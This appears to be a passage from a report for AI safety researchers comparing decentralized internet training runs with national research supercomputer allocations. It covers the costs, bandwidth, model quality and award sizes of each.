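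Activations are smaller than gradients but still too large to send quickly over the internet. Each layer passes on 5,120 numbers per token, so a 4,096-token text produces 671 megabits at every boundary between stages. Sending that much data over a 200-megabit-per-second link takes over three seconds, while a contributor's GPU typically finished its calculation in about 0.3 seconds.

Agora uses subspace compression to make the signal between machines about 100 times smaller. Each layer adds its output, a list of 5,120 numbers, to a running total that passes through the whole model. Avraham and colleagues require every output to be a mixture of the same 51 or so fixed patterns. After subtracting a part that both machines already know, the running total is also a mixture of those patterns. The sender therefore transmits only the amount of each pattern, about 51 numbers per token, and the receiver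 can rebuild all 5,120 numbers exactly.

The compression loses no information in transit, but it leaves the model with fewer trainable parameters. The Pluralis model has 8.6 billion, while an unrestricted model of the same shape would have about 12 billion. Avraham and colleagues compared its progress with that of a model trained with the same restriction on a conventional cluster, so the comparison tests the effect of unreliable machines but not the effect of the compression.

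The copies of each stage must also stay similar. Every stage has at least four layers, and a single layer has about 310 million parameters, or 10 gigabits at 32 bits each. Agora's machines therefore use sparse averaging, in which they average only 5% of their weights at a time, once every 20 steps. They average a different 5% each time, so they cover all the weights every 400 steps, which took about five and a half hours in this run.

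Machines average their weights in the background while training continues. This works despite the delay because weights change only slightly from one step to the next, whereas a gradient is useful only for the step that produced it. Each machine has trained further by the time an average arrives, so it takes the difference between the average and the weights it sent, and adds that to its current weights. This preserves its recent progress.

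### Why larger models need relatively less bandwidth

Pipeline splitting gets easier as models get wider. A layer that passes on d numbers per token has about 12d² parameters, so its computation grows with the square of d, while the traffic between stages grows only in proportion to d. Doubling the width quadruples the computation but only doubles the traffic, so each unit of computation needs half the bandwidth. According to Epoch AI, the SWARM paper calls this the square-cube law. Putting more layers in a stage also helps, because it adds computation without adding traffic. For a stage with L layers and signals compressed by a factor of c, the computation per unit of traffic is proportional to L × d × c.

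One of Agora's middle stages has four layers and a width of 5,120. Its forward pass takes about 2 × 4 × 12 × 5,120², or 2.5 billion, FLOP per token. The compressed signal is about 200 bytes per token, so the machine does roughly 12 million FLOP for every byte it sends. At twice the width and the same compression ratio, it would do 25 million.

This advantage doesn't extend to averaging the weights, because the amount of data to average grows as fast as the computation. Wider layers also take more memory, so a small GPU can hold fewer of them. The model then needs more stages, and each stage adds another round trip to the coordinating program.

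### Generating attempts in many places

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across scattered machines than pre-training, and the INTELLECT-2 run divided it among more than 800. When reinforcement learning is used to fine-tune a language model, the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A 500-token attempt is a few kilobytes of text, so scattered machines can easily send their attempts to the central machines that update the model.

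The heavier traffic goes out to the scattered machines, which need new copies of the model as it changes. INTELLECT-2 trained a 32-billion-parameter model, and downloading its 64 gigabytes of weights over a 200-megabit-per-second link takes 43 minutes. Asynchronous reinforcement learning avoids most of the waiting by letting machines keep generating attempts while the new weights arrive, using a version of the model that is often two to five updates old.

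This suits fine-tuning because the project starts from an existing open-weight model and most of the GPU time goes to generating attempts. Generating an attempt involves less arithmetic than training on it but takes more GPU-hours, because the chip has to read the weights from memory repeatedly. INTELLECT-2 also needed extra attempts because it discarded groups that didn't show which approach was better. According to Epoch AI, the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model.

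Someone still has to provide the central group, and each participant needs enough memory to run the model. A 32-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits doesn't fit on a gaming card. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-2, ran its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

### What the savings cost

Peers that train separately move in different directions, and averaging their weights wastes some of their work. Charles and colleagues measured the loss of quality by training models with DiLoCo on a fixed number of tokens, divided among different numbers of peers. This table gives the change in loss compared with ordinary training, where a positive number is worse:

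| Model size | 2 peers | 4 peers | 8 peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million parameters | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

These small percentages matter because it takes a lot of computing to lower a model's loss by even 1%. Epoch AI estimates from these results that going from one peer to eight is like cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending the trend to 10,000 peers gives a factor of six.

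The factor of six is very uncertain, because Charles and colleagues never used more than eight peers. In the simplest formula they fitted, loss is proportional to N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116 for N parameters and M peers. If the training text grows in proportion to the model, that formula implies a factor of about nine for 10,000 peers. But in the formula, extra peers raise the loss by the same percentage at every model size, while the table shows that this increase shrinks as models grow. The true factor for a very large model could therefore be well below six.

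There is little reason to recruit thousands of peers to train a small model anyway. In another test by Douillard and colleagues, each new peer added compute and data, so going from 8 peers to 64 used eight times as much compute. Perplexity improved only from 15.02 to 14.96.

*SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different way for peers to exchange updates that may reduce the damage. Each peer communicates with a changing selection of the others, so the copies never become fully identical. Because the copies differ, a peer can't just apply another peer's changes to its own weights, so peers send the new values of selected parameters instead. They also keep an error buffer, as in SparseLoCo. In simulations with a 134-million-parameter model, going from 8 peers to 128 raised the loss by 1.3%, compared with 5.6% when each peer sent its whole model to two others.

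SPICE isn't ready for training large models over home connections. The peers exchanged values after every step, and each contacted half of the others. With 128 peers, each peer sends 64 messages per step, and each message contains about 3% of the parameters, for a total of about two whole models. Cagnasso and colleagues measured its speed on eight GPUs in a single machine, mostly with bandwidth artificially limited to between 1 and 10 gigabits a second. Still, the simulations suggest better methods of exchange can prevent much of the damage from adding peers.

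The hardware requirements exclude many volunteers. Agora accepted single GPUs with 24 gigabytes of memory, but participants also needed 80 gigabytes of RAM, a download speed of 200 megabits a second and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds. Avraham and colleagues estimated that a contributor might have to send and receive at least 113 megabits a second, nearly twice the home upload speed Epoch AI used in its calculations. Contributors could hold only the five middle stages, while Pluralis ran the first and last stages and calculated all the averages on its own machines.

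Compression doesn't remove network delay. Agora contributors with more than the minimum bandwidth didn't get more work done, but those with the longest delays completed about 40% fewer batches than those with the shortest, partly because they tended to have slower GPUs. Overall, Agora processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster for the same rated computing power.

University groups are better placed than hobbyists to use the methods that need a full copy of the model. Four H100s have more than enough memory to fully train a 7-billion-parameter model. Suppose ten well-equipped groups each contribute four H100s to pre-train such a model on 500 billion tokens. The computing would take 15 days, versus five months for one group alone. With SparseLoCo and 30 steps per round, each round would take about five minutes to compute. Sending one update and fetching nine would add 42 seconds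 per round at 110 megabits a second up and 500 down, extending the run to 17 days. If ten peers reduce quality about as much as eight do in Epoch AI's estimate, matching the quality of a model trained on a single cluster would take 26 days. The groups would avoid about $43,000 in rent but would have to give up all 40 chips for most of a month.

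## How good are the models trained over the internet, and whom do they serve?

In theory, ten university groups with four H100s each could together train a 7-billion-parameter model in under a month. But companies that build decentralized networks have started the main runs so far, mostly to show that their networks work.

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2. Nous Research, which develops open-weight models, trained Consilience 40B on its Psyche network. Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B, and Pluralis used Agora to train Pluralis-8B. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes the model of the same name from Macrocosmos, the newest company in the table.

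| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants and entry rules | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 machines with eight H100s each, from an approved list | 32.7 |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved list | 24.2 |
| INTELLECT-2 | 2025 | 32 billion | – | – | More than 800 machines | – |
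| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70 peers, about 17 at a time; open to anyone with eight B200s | 67.1 |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 330 outside machines, about 60 at a time; open to anyone with an accepted GPU | – |
| Orion-100B | mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 48 A100s hired by the company | – |
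| Llama 2 70B, for comparison | 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | Trained centrally by Meta | 65.6 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The scores come from Lidin and colleagues, who tested all the models with the same software. The FLOP figures follow the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, except for Pluralis-8B, whose developers measured the total. INTELLECT-2 has no pre-training figures because it fine-tuned an existing open-weight model, QwQ-32B. The reports on Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B contain no test scores.

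### How good the models are

The early results were poor. INTELLECT-1 did only a little better than guessing, and the version of Consilience that Lidin and colleagues tested did no better than guessing. Decentralization may not be the main reason for INTELLECT-1's weakness, though. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from around the same time trained with a similar amount of compute.

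Covenant-72B is much better. It scored 67.1 on MMLU, compared with 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, and used a little over half as much compute. However, Llama 2 was ahead on five of the seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran, by as much as 5.4 points. Covenant-72B also had newer training data. Most of its text came from DCLM, a carefully filtered collection of web pages released after Llama 2, and its last 14 billion tokens included a lot of mathematics, code and worked instructions. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled. It shows that a run over the internet can produce a model that would have been respectable in 2023, but not how much quality was lost by training that way.

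A model that would have been respectable in 2023 was far behind by 2026. Clark (2026) judged in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might now find it old-fashioned. Its chat version scored 40.9 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. DeepSeek reported 75.9 for the chat version of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since then. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, 13 times as many as Covenant-72B.

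The gap matters more for safety research than the scores suggest. Covenant AI fine-tuned the chat version on texts of at most 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, and left out examples of step-by-step reasoning, so the chat version is a poor subject for studying deception over long tasks. Current open-weight models can handle such tasks, and researchers can download them without joining a network.

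Orion-100B has the most parameters in the table, but it had almost no training and is not a useful model. By the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule, a model of its size needs about 2 trillion tokens, some 1,800 times as many as it got. At the run's training speed of 9,000 tokens a second, that would have taken seven years, plus time for synchronizing. Macrocosmos stopped the run after about two days because of the cost. The company had split the model into 16 stages, kept three copies of each, and spread the 48 chips over five data centers in the United States. Cruz presents the run as a test of the system, and it was a fairly successful one. Excluding the pauses to synchronize, the chips trained about 65% as fast as they would have in one building.

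### How much of Pluralis-8B came from volunteers

Pluralis-8B is the best evidence on what happens when anyone with a suitable GPU can join. Training took 40 days in May and June 2026. Avraham and colleagues counted 330 contributor machines, run by 176 operators, with 669 joins and 607 departures. Some machines left and came back several times. At around step 40,000, many machines left at once and the loss rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps.

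Pluralis had more volunteers than it could use. Requests to join came from 612 internet addresses, but only 208 of them got a machine in. The company admitted about 60 machines at a time because each extra copy of a stage makes averaging harder and the copies more likely to diverge. Recruiting more people therefore wouldn't necessarily have made the run faster.

The machines were also rather unlike home computers. The median contributor had 504 gigabytes of RAM, and 22% of the machines used the L40S, a data-center GPU. Many were probably servers, and some may have been rented.

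Avraham and colleagues don't state how much of the work Pluralis's own machines did, but their hardware figures allow an estimate. Pluralis alone ran the first and last stages, which had 30% of the network's rated computing power. It also ran four machines in each of the five middle stages. If those 20 machines had the same cards as its others, Pluralis supplied about 56% of that power. It also trained the model alone for the first 5,000 of the 60,000 steps.

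The final loss was 2.41. A run on a conventional cluster, which covered only the first 27,000 steps, did slightly better over that period. Pluralis had planned its learning rate schedule for 154,900 steps, so the rate was still over 60% of its peak when training stopped. Models usually improve as the learning rate falls toward zero, so a schedule planned for 60,000 steps would probably have produced a better model from the same compute.

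### What pooling gains over renting

By the rule of thumb, training Pluralis-8B took 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, that is about 18,000 H100-hours, while the measured total is about 21,400. A group that rented 100 H100s could do the same work in seven to nine days for $53,000 to $63,000. Pluralis needed 40 days and a great deal of engineering to collect compute from outsiders. If they supplied 44% of the total, their share was worth at most $28,000, or about $160 per operator.

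The comparison is less one-sided for Covenant-72B, which took about 330,000 H100-hours. Renting them would cost $970,000, more than most safety groups could find, but renting the peers' machines would have cost even more. Cruz puts the rent of a server with eight B200s at about $50 an hour. Each peer processed 11.8 million tokens in a round of about 21 minutes, so 1.1 trillion tokens required roughly 33,000 server-hours, which would cost $1.6 million. On average, 24.4 peers submitted work and the system used the work of only 16.9. Including the peers whose work wasn't used raises the cost to about $2.4 million. These estimates depend on rounds taking the same time throughout, but they suggest that the network used substantially more resources than a well-run cluster would have.

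Cruz argues that splitting the model makes decentralized training cheaper. One complete copy of Orion-100B needs 16 A100s, which cost as little as $20 an hour, while a Covenant peer's eight B200s cost $50 an hour. But the B200s have a combined rated speed about 3.6 times that of the 16 A100s, so they are cheaper for the same amount of arithmetic. Orion's advantage is that someone can join with one A100 at $1.25 an hour.

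Pooling can still make sense if participants own machines that would otherwise sit idle. It also makes sense for an organizer who can attract chips but not cash, for instance by paying in a token whose price investors have driven up. If the participants rent their machines, they would do better to give the organizer the money. A safety group with a $60,000 grant could rent a cluster, choose the model and data, and finish in just over a week.

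### Whether the networks are catching up

Higher costs would matter less if pools could become far larger than anything a nonprofit can rent. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest decentralized training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The largest training runs overall were growing about fivefold a year. Decentralized runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than the biggest runs, such as the one for xAI's Grok 4. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

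Epoch AI doubted that networks could gather enough chips to do this before 2030. It used two precedents to estimate how much they could grow. At its peak speed, Folding@home could have done 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about as much as it took to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth around $30 billion, enough to build an AI data center that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. Training runs could also last longer, so the total compute per run could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000.

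Both precedents are optimistic comparisons. Folding@home reached its peak during a pandemic, and most of the home computers it used couldn't have met Agora's entry requirements. Bitcoin shows how much money a network can attract when it pays its participants, but its specialized mining chips can't train a language model. Epoch AI's view that the current growth could last three to six years is also doubtful, because at a growth rate of 20 times a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years.

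The 2026 runs suggest that growth has slowed. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, released about 15 months earlier. Growth of 20 times a year would have produced a 42-fold increase. Compute instead grew about fivefold a year, which is only enough to keep pace with the largest models. Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B used less compute than INTELLECT-1. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and one very large run since the summer could change it, but the forecast looks too optimistic so far.

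Epoch AI probably overestimated the speed of Covenant AI's network as well. Its estimate was 9 × 10^17 FLOP a second, at which training Covenant-72B would have taken six days. The round times that Lidin and colleagues reported imply that training took about 80 days, at roughly 7 × 10^16 FLOP a second. At that speed, the network would have been over 4,000 times slower than the largest data centers, compared with about 300 times slower under Epoch AI's estimate.

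### Who chooses the model and who pays

Anyone can contribute to a permissionless network, but contributors don't decide what to train. Pluralis chose the design, the data, the hardware and the day the run ended. To show that Agora could work without powerful chips, Pluralis admitted only consumer and workstation cards and the L40S, so a university group with four H100s couldn't have joined.

Contributing doesn't necessarily give a researcher the model, either. Avraham and colleagues say Agora is divided into stages so that no single party ever has all the weights. But in this run, Pluralis had machines in every stage and stored regular copies, so it could have assembled the whole model. The company hopes that later networks will make the weights impossible to extract, which would let contributors share in the income from the model. That income might pay for larger runs, but keeping the weights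 inaccessible would rule out most study of the model's internals.

Companies also use their networks for their own products. In *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, Nous Research describes fine-tuning a 36-billion-parameter chat model on 24 Psyche machines. The company emphasizes the model's top score on RefusalBench, a test that favors models that rarely refuse requests. A safety researcher might have chosen a different goal. Prime Intellect, meanwhile, returned to centralized training for INTELLECT-3. Epoch AI thought that INTELLECT-3's success would prepare the way for larger decentralized runs, but for the time being centralized training was the best use of Prime Intellect's effort.

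Covenant AI's dispute with Bittensor illustrates a risk of relying on a token for funding. Bittensor is a cryptocurrency network divided into subnets, each with its own task and token. It issues new tokens to reward the people who run the subnets and those who contribute machines. On 9 April 2026, about a month after the release of Covenant-72B, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving the network. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network while claiming that nobody did. Dare said that Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant AI's subnets. Unchained's *Covenant AI Calls Bittensor 'Decentralization Theatre,' Exits Network as TAO Falls 15%* says this would have ended the team's income.

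Steeves denied that he could suspend payments alone. In The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder*, he admitted selling some of the subnets' tokens but said the subnets "were not running" at the time. The public evidence doesn't settle who was right. Either way, anyone who had kept their pay in the token of the subnet that trained Covenant-72B lost almost 63% of its value in a day. The token had risen about 400% in the previous month.

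Dare promised to continue elsewhere, but there seems to be no public record of a Covenant AI training run since. The subnet continued after the company left, and BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described the subnet's plans for a model about 14 times the size of Covenant-72B. A safety project that had depended on Covenant AI for a second run, or for a version of the model trained on different data, would have had to start again with new organizers.

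### What safety researchers gain

The most useful product of these networks may be their checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. Covenant AI released intermediate and final checkpoints of Covenant-72B under a license that lets anyone use and alter them. A researcher can use them to look for when a behavior first appears and compare the model's internals before and after. Most of the training text came from DCLM, a public dataset, so the researcher can also search that text for possible causes.

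Studying the checkpoints is cheap compared with training. At 16 bits, the weights take 144 gigabytes and fit on two H200s, which cost about $14 an hour. Studying ten checkpoints for a day each would cost about $3,300. But the checkpoints all come from a single run, so researchers can't use them to tell whether a behavior would appear again with different data or a different random start.

This benefit to researchers comes from the organizers' decision to publish, and it doesn't require decentralized training. LLM360, an open research project, also published intermediate checkpoints of K2, a 65-billion-parameter model that it trained on a conventional cluster. K2 scored 65.5 on MMLU, almost the same as Covenant-72B.

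Hermes 4.3 is a less common case because Nous Research released two versions, one trained on Psyche and one on a conventional cluster. The Psyche version did better on the company's tests. Safety researchers could check whether the two also differ in honesty or in how easily users can talk them into harmful behavior. A difference would be hard to explain, since the training algorithms differed as well as the machines' locations, but finding none would make decentralized fine-tuning a more credible tool for safety experiments.

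Researchers can also run a network themselves. Pluralis has published Agora's code, and a few universities that trust one another could use it without tokens or unknown participants. They would choose the model and keep the weights, but they would also have to do the coordinating work that Pluralis did.

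## What can safety researchers get from national research clouds?

A safety researcher who doesn't want to organize a training network can apply for time on a public supercomputer instead. The United States, Britain, the European Union, Switzerland, Canada and India all have research clouds that support AI work, and most are free for academics. The largest machines have thousands of data-center chips in one building, so their users don't need the compression methods that make decentralized training possible. Researchers must justify each request and usually have to use the time before it expires.

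### How an allocation works

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), for example, gives researchers time on machines at university and government computing centers, along with computing that companies donate. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds much of the country's academic research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024.

A standard application is up to three pages long, and researchers can submit one at any time. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that follow. At least two reviewers consider whether the project fits NAIRR's focus areas, the method is feasible and the team is ready to start. A committee then matches successful projects to machines and may grant less machine time than requested. Applicants get a decision within three months, and getting set up on a machine takes another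 one to three weeks. The wait seems to have grown, since NAIRR Pilot promised in its 2024 *Frequently Asked Questions* that most decisions would come by the end of the following month.

Reviewers look closely at how applicants calculated the compute they request. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) criticizes a sample request for 18,000 hours on four-GPU machines, or 72,000 GPU-hours, because the applicants didn't explain how that figure related to their earlier experiments, which had taken 1,000 to 2,000 GPU-hours each. In a request the paper calls excellent, the applicants start from a measured 500 A100-hours per training run, plan 200 runs, and divide them between GPUs and another type of chip. Teams without measurements can request a start-up project, which gives them up to three months on one machine. Decisions on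 start-up projects take about two weeks.

Researchers must use a standard award within 12 months. If the time runs out, they can request a supplement through a similar process or submit a new proposal.

A safety charity can apply to NAIRR without a university partner. ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a call for proposals from a national laboratory's computing center, lists nonprofits among the eligible organizations. Foreign citizens can take part through an eligible organization in the United States, although a few machines have citizenship rules. Researchers based abroad can't, and neither can people without an institution, because NAIRR rejects applications from personal email addresses. Applicants also need their own money for salaries. *One Year In*, by OpenMined, one of NAIRR's nonprofit partners, reports that in early 2025 nonprofits accounted for 5% of requests and the leading research universities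 for 69%.

For smaller needs, an older NSF program called ACCESS may be quicker. NJEdge (2026) describes four tiers, with applications ranging from an abstract to a ten-page proposal, and reports that ACCESS approves most requests in under 24 hours.

### Where the American chips come from

In September 2026, NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run NAIRR's operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) lists the new center's duties as building the application website, coordinating the organizations that supply computing, and training and helping users. The list doesn't include buying chips. For comparison, $7 million a year would rent about 270 H100s full time at the late-November price. The award helps make a temporary service permanent. The pilot was originally due to end in January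 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*.

Some of NAIRR's chips come from federally funded machines. Dahan and colleagues list 1,360 H100s and similar Grace Hopper chips at five centers, about 870 A100s and many older GPUs. ACCESS also allocates time on some of these machines.

Companies provide much of the rest. UIDP, an association of universities and companies, reported during the pilot that NSF had invested $30 million while industry was contributing $80 million a year in kind. But donors can stop contributing. Nvidia had promised $24 million of computing on its DGX Cloud, but in January 2026 Dahan and colleagues listed that service as "on pause", along with Amazon's and Google's clouds. Other donations continued, including one million H100-hours from the cloud company Voltage Park, as described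 in its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025).

Donors also have a role in allocation, because each has a representative on the matching committee. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask NAIRR to hide their proposals from the other partners. A researcher who plans to look for faults in a donor's models would be wise to make this request.

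### How much time projects get

NAIRR has no upper limit on requests, and there seems to be no published breakdown of award sizes. Demand was much greater than supply in the first year, when researchers requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours. The 1,360 newest chips would take over eight years to provide that many. By spring 2025, though, the NAIRR Pilot had received over 600 requests and approved 350 projects, so more than half of applicants may have received something.

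CSET, the Georgetown research center, estimated in 2024 that the NAIRR pilot had about 3.3 million GPU-hours or node-hours to give out (a node is one server, usually with several GPUs), equal to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If that total assumes chips running at full rated speed, researchers could expect to get about 40% of it, or 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Divided among the 250 projects that NAIRR supported in its first year, that is a rough average of 3,600 H100-hours each. The average is probably higher now, because Voltage Park's donation alone would have roughly doubled the total.

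NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes an award of similar size. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on Lonestar, a Texas machine with A100 GPUs.

The Department of Energy makes much larger awards through a separate competition, the ALCC. DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* caps requests at 300,000 node-hours on Perlmutter, where each node has four A100s, and at two million on Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. These machines mainly serve the department's own scientific priorities, so a safety project would need a strong connection to those priorities.

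The number of safety projects is just as hard to determine. NAIRR reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, but NSF doesn't seem to have published a count that separates safety from other AI research. The first call, in early 2024, was about safe and trustworthy AI, and 35 projects received access in the first round, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes later projects such as a study of hidden attacks on coding assistants and the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service for inspecting large models. Most of NSF's other examples apply AI to subjects such as farming and medicine.

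### How other countries compare

Several other public systems have more modern chips than NAIRR. Many of the chips in this table are GH200s, which combine an H100-generation GPU with an ordinary processor. The chip counts are approximate.

| System | Main AI chips | Who can use it | Time available | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (United States) | 1,360 H100s and GH200s, shared with other programs | Organizations in the US, including nonprofits | No fixed limit; 12 months | Up to 3 months; 2 weeks for start-up projects |
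| AI Research Resource (Britain) | 5,448 GH200s in Isambard-AI, plus a second machine, Zenith | UK-based researchers in universities, companies and other organizations | 10,000 GPU-hours in 3 months, or 50,000 to 1.4 million in 6 or 12 months | At least 5 weeks after the 2026 deadline for large projects |
| EuroHPC (European Union and partners) | 24,000 GH200s in JUPITER; 14,000 A100s in Leonardo; 12,000 AMD MI250Xs in LUMI | Researchers and companies in participating countries | Depends on the route; the largest awards exceed 50,000 GPU-hours | Days or weeks for companies; months for the largest science calls |
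| Alps (Switzerland) | 10,000 GH200s | Mainly Swiss institutions and their partners | Set by each call | Set by each call |
| Digital Research Alliance (Canada) | About 1,500 H100s, plus older and smaller chips | Academics in Canada and people they sponsor | Spare capacity without a limit; guaranteed priority through a yearly competition | None for spare capacity; months for the competition |
| IndiaAI Mission (India) | More than 38,000 chips of various types | Start-ups, researchers and public bodies in India | Subsidized rental, at an average of about 65 rupees (under a dollar) an hour | Varies |

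Britain's smallest award, Gateway, gives first-time users and others up to 10,000 GPU-hours. The national research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), gives the largest awards through a competition. UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026) offered 8 million GPU-hours in total, and applicants had to review up to five of one another's proposals. UKRI sorts proposals into three tiers and uses a partial lottery to choose among those that are good enough. This avoids the slow committees that *FAIR-Compute* (2026) describes at older British facilities, where decisions arrive months after a call opens.

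A small nonprofit may find the British rules expensive. If a small non-academic organization applies to do industrial research, the free computing can make up at most 70% of the project's cost. At the late-November H100 price, the minimum award of 50,000 hours would be worth $147,500, so the organization would have to spend at least $63,000 of its own money. Academic applicants don't have to make this contribution.

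In Canada, a researcher with an account can submit jobs without a proposal. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) reports that many groups without an award use at least as much computing as the minimum award would give them, provided they keep jobs in the queue and tolerate longer waits. This access could suit evaluations made up of many short runs, but not a training run that needs dozens of GPUs at once.

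India's scheme is more like a discount on commercial rental than a research grant. It helps groups that have some money, but it doesn't solve the problem for academics with no cloud computing budget.

### What public machines can train

Public machines can train models far larger than any the decentralized networks have produced. The best example from a research group is Apertus, a family of open models that ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. The larger model has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens using up to 4,096 of the GH200s in Alps. They estimated that such a run would take about 90 days once the system was working well, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, which is more than Britain's entire 2026 call.

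Apertus took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the rule of thumb, 13 times as much as Covenant-72B. Its developers released intermediate checkpoints and the means to reconstruct the training data, so it offers safety researchers the same advantages as Covenant-72B. But Apertus was a national project involving the institution that runs the supercomputer, so an outside group couldn't expect a comparable award for a safety experiment.

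In November 2026, a European consortium reported tests of an even larger model on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany that hundreds of projects share. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 952 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active for each token. One copy of the model occupied 384 GH200 chips. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training such a model takes about 15 terabytes of memory, not counting the memory needed for the text being processed, and those chips have 37 terabytes in total.

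At first, each GPU processed 90 tokens a second. The connections between servers were 36 times slower than the connection between each GPU and its own processor, so the GPUs spent much of their time waiting. The engineers reduced the traffic between servers and moved some temporary data into the processors' memory, which helped raise the speed to about 1,300 tokens a second. One copy of the model could then train on a trillion tokens in 23 days instead of 11 months, using 214,000 GPU-hours.

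Simpson reports tests of training speed, not a finished model, so it's too early to judge the result. The user was also an atypical research group, a consortium of two institutes of Fraunhofer, a German research organization, and Domyn, a Milan company that has raised about $1.1 billion, mostly in debt, according to The Next Web. The consortium won its place through an EU competition to build an open model in all 24 official languages. The tests show that shared public hardware can handle a trillion-parameter model if the team includes excellent engineers. A small safety group with the same chips might not have improved much on the original speed.

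### How many experiments an allocation buys

The 7-billion-parameter pre-training run from the earlier examples takes 14,600 H100-hours. The next table shows how many such runs different allocations would cover, counting a GH200 as one H100 and an A100 as half an H100, the ratio used in the request that Michael and Middelkoop praised.

| Allocation | H100-hours | Complete runs it would cover |
|---|---|---|
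| Average NAIRR project, estimated for the first year | 3,600 | 0.2 |
| British Gateway award | 10,000 | 0.7 |
| The sample NAIRR request for 50,000 A100-hours (GPU part only) | 25,000 | 1.7 |
| Smallest award in Britain's 2026 open call | 50,000 | 3.4 |
| Largest Perlmutter request | 600,000 | 41 |
| Largest award in Britain's 2026 open call | 1.4 million | 96 |

A typical allocation therefore wouldn't cover even one run. A six-run comparison of treated and untreated models would take 87,600 H100-hours, which is well within the British open call's range but about 24 times the estimated NAIRR average.

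The same average NAIRR allocation would cover 450 of the one-hour fine-tuning jobs on eight H100s priced earlier, or keep a trillion-parameter model loaded on twelve 96-gigabyte chips for 12 days. National research clouds can already supply enough compute for many fine-tuning and interpretability studies, but rarely enough for repeated pre-training.

At the late-November price, 3,600 H100-hours cost about $10,600. A well-funded charity might reasonably pay that to avoid a three-month wait. The free award is much more valuable to a PhD student with no cloud budget.

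### Queues, priorities and dangerous experiments

Researchers who win an allocation may still have to wait for chips, because users of shared machines submit jobs to a queue. Many centers also stop each job after a day or two, so long training runs have to save their progress and restart. These waits and time limits are manageable for training but awkward for someone who wants to keep a large model loaded and explore it interactively.

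Some facilities also take back unused time. *FAIR-Compute* reports that DiRAC, a British supercomputing service, cancels unused credits every quarter and reviews projects that use too little of their allocation. Safety researchers often run a burst of experiments and then spend weeks studying the results, so rules like these can penalize a sensible way of working. UKRI can also pause a project on Isambard-AI for urgent national needs.

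Official priorities may be a bigger obstacle. Britain's 2026 open call favored AI for scientific discovery and fields such as fusion and medicine. Safety wasn't on the list, although a project on new algorithms might have qualified. JUPITER's AI Factory, one of the EU's support centers for AI users, has a similar emphasis. Regione Emilia-Romagna's *JUPITER AND ITS AI FACTORY* lists health, energy, finance and manufacturing among the factory's fields. NAIRR is more open to safety research. Its 2024 focus areas included AI safety by name, and the current list has "interpretability, security and trust" instead. That still covers much safety research, but the change shows that an agency can redefine what it supports within two years.

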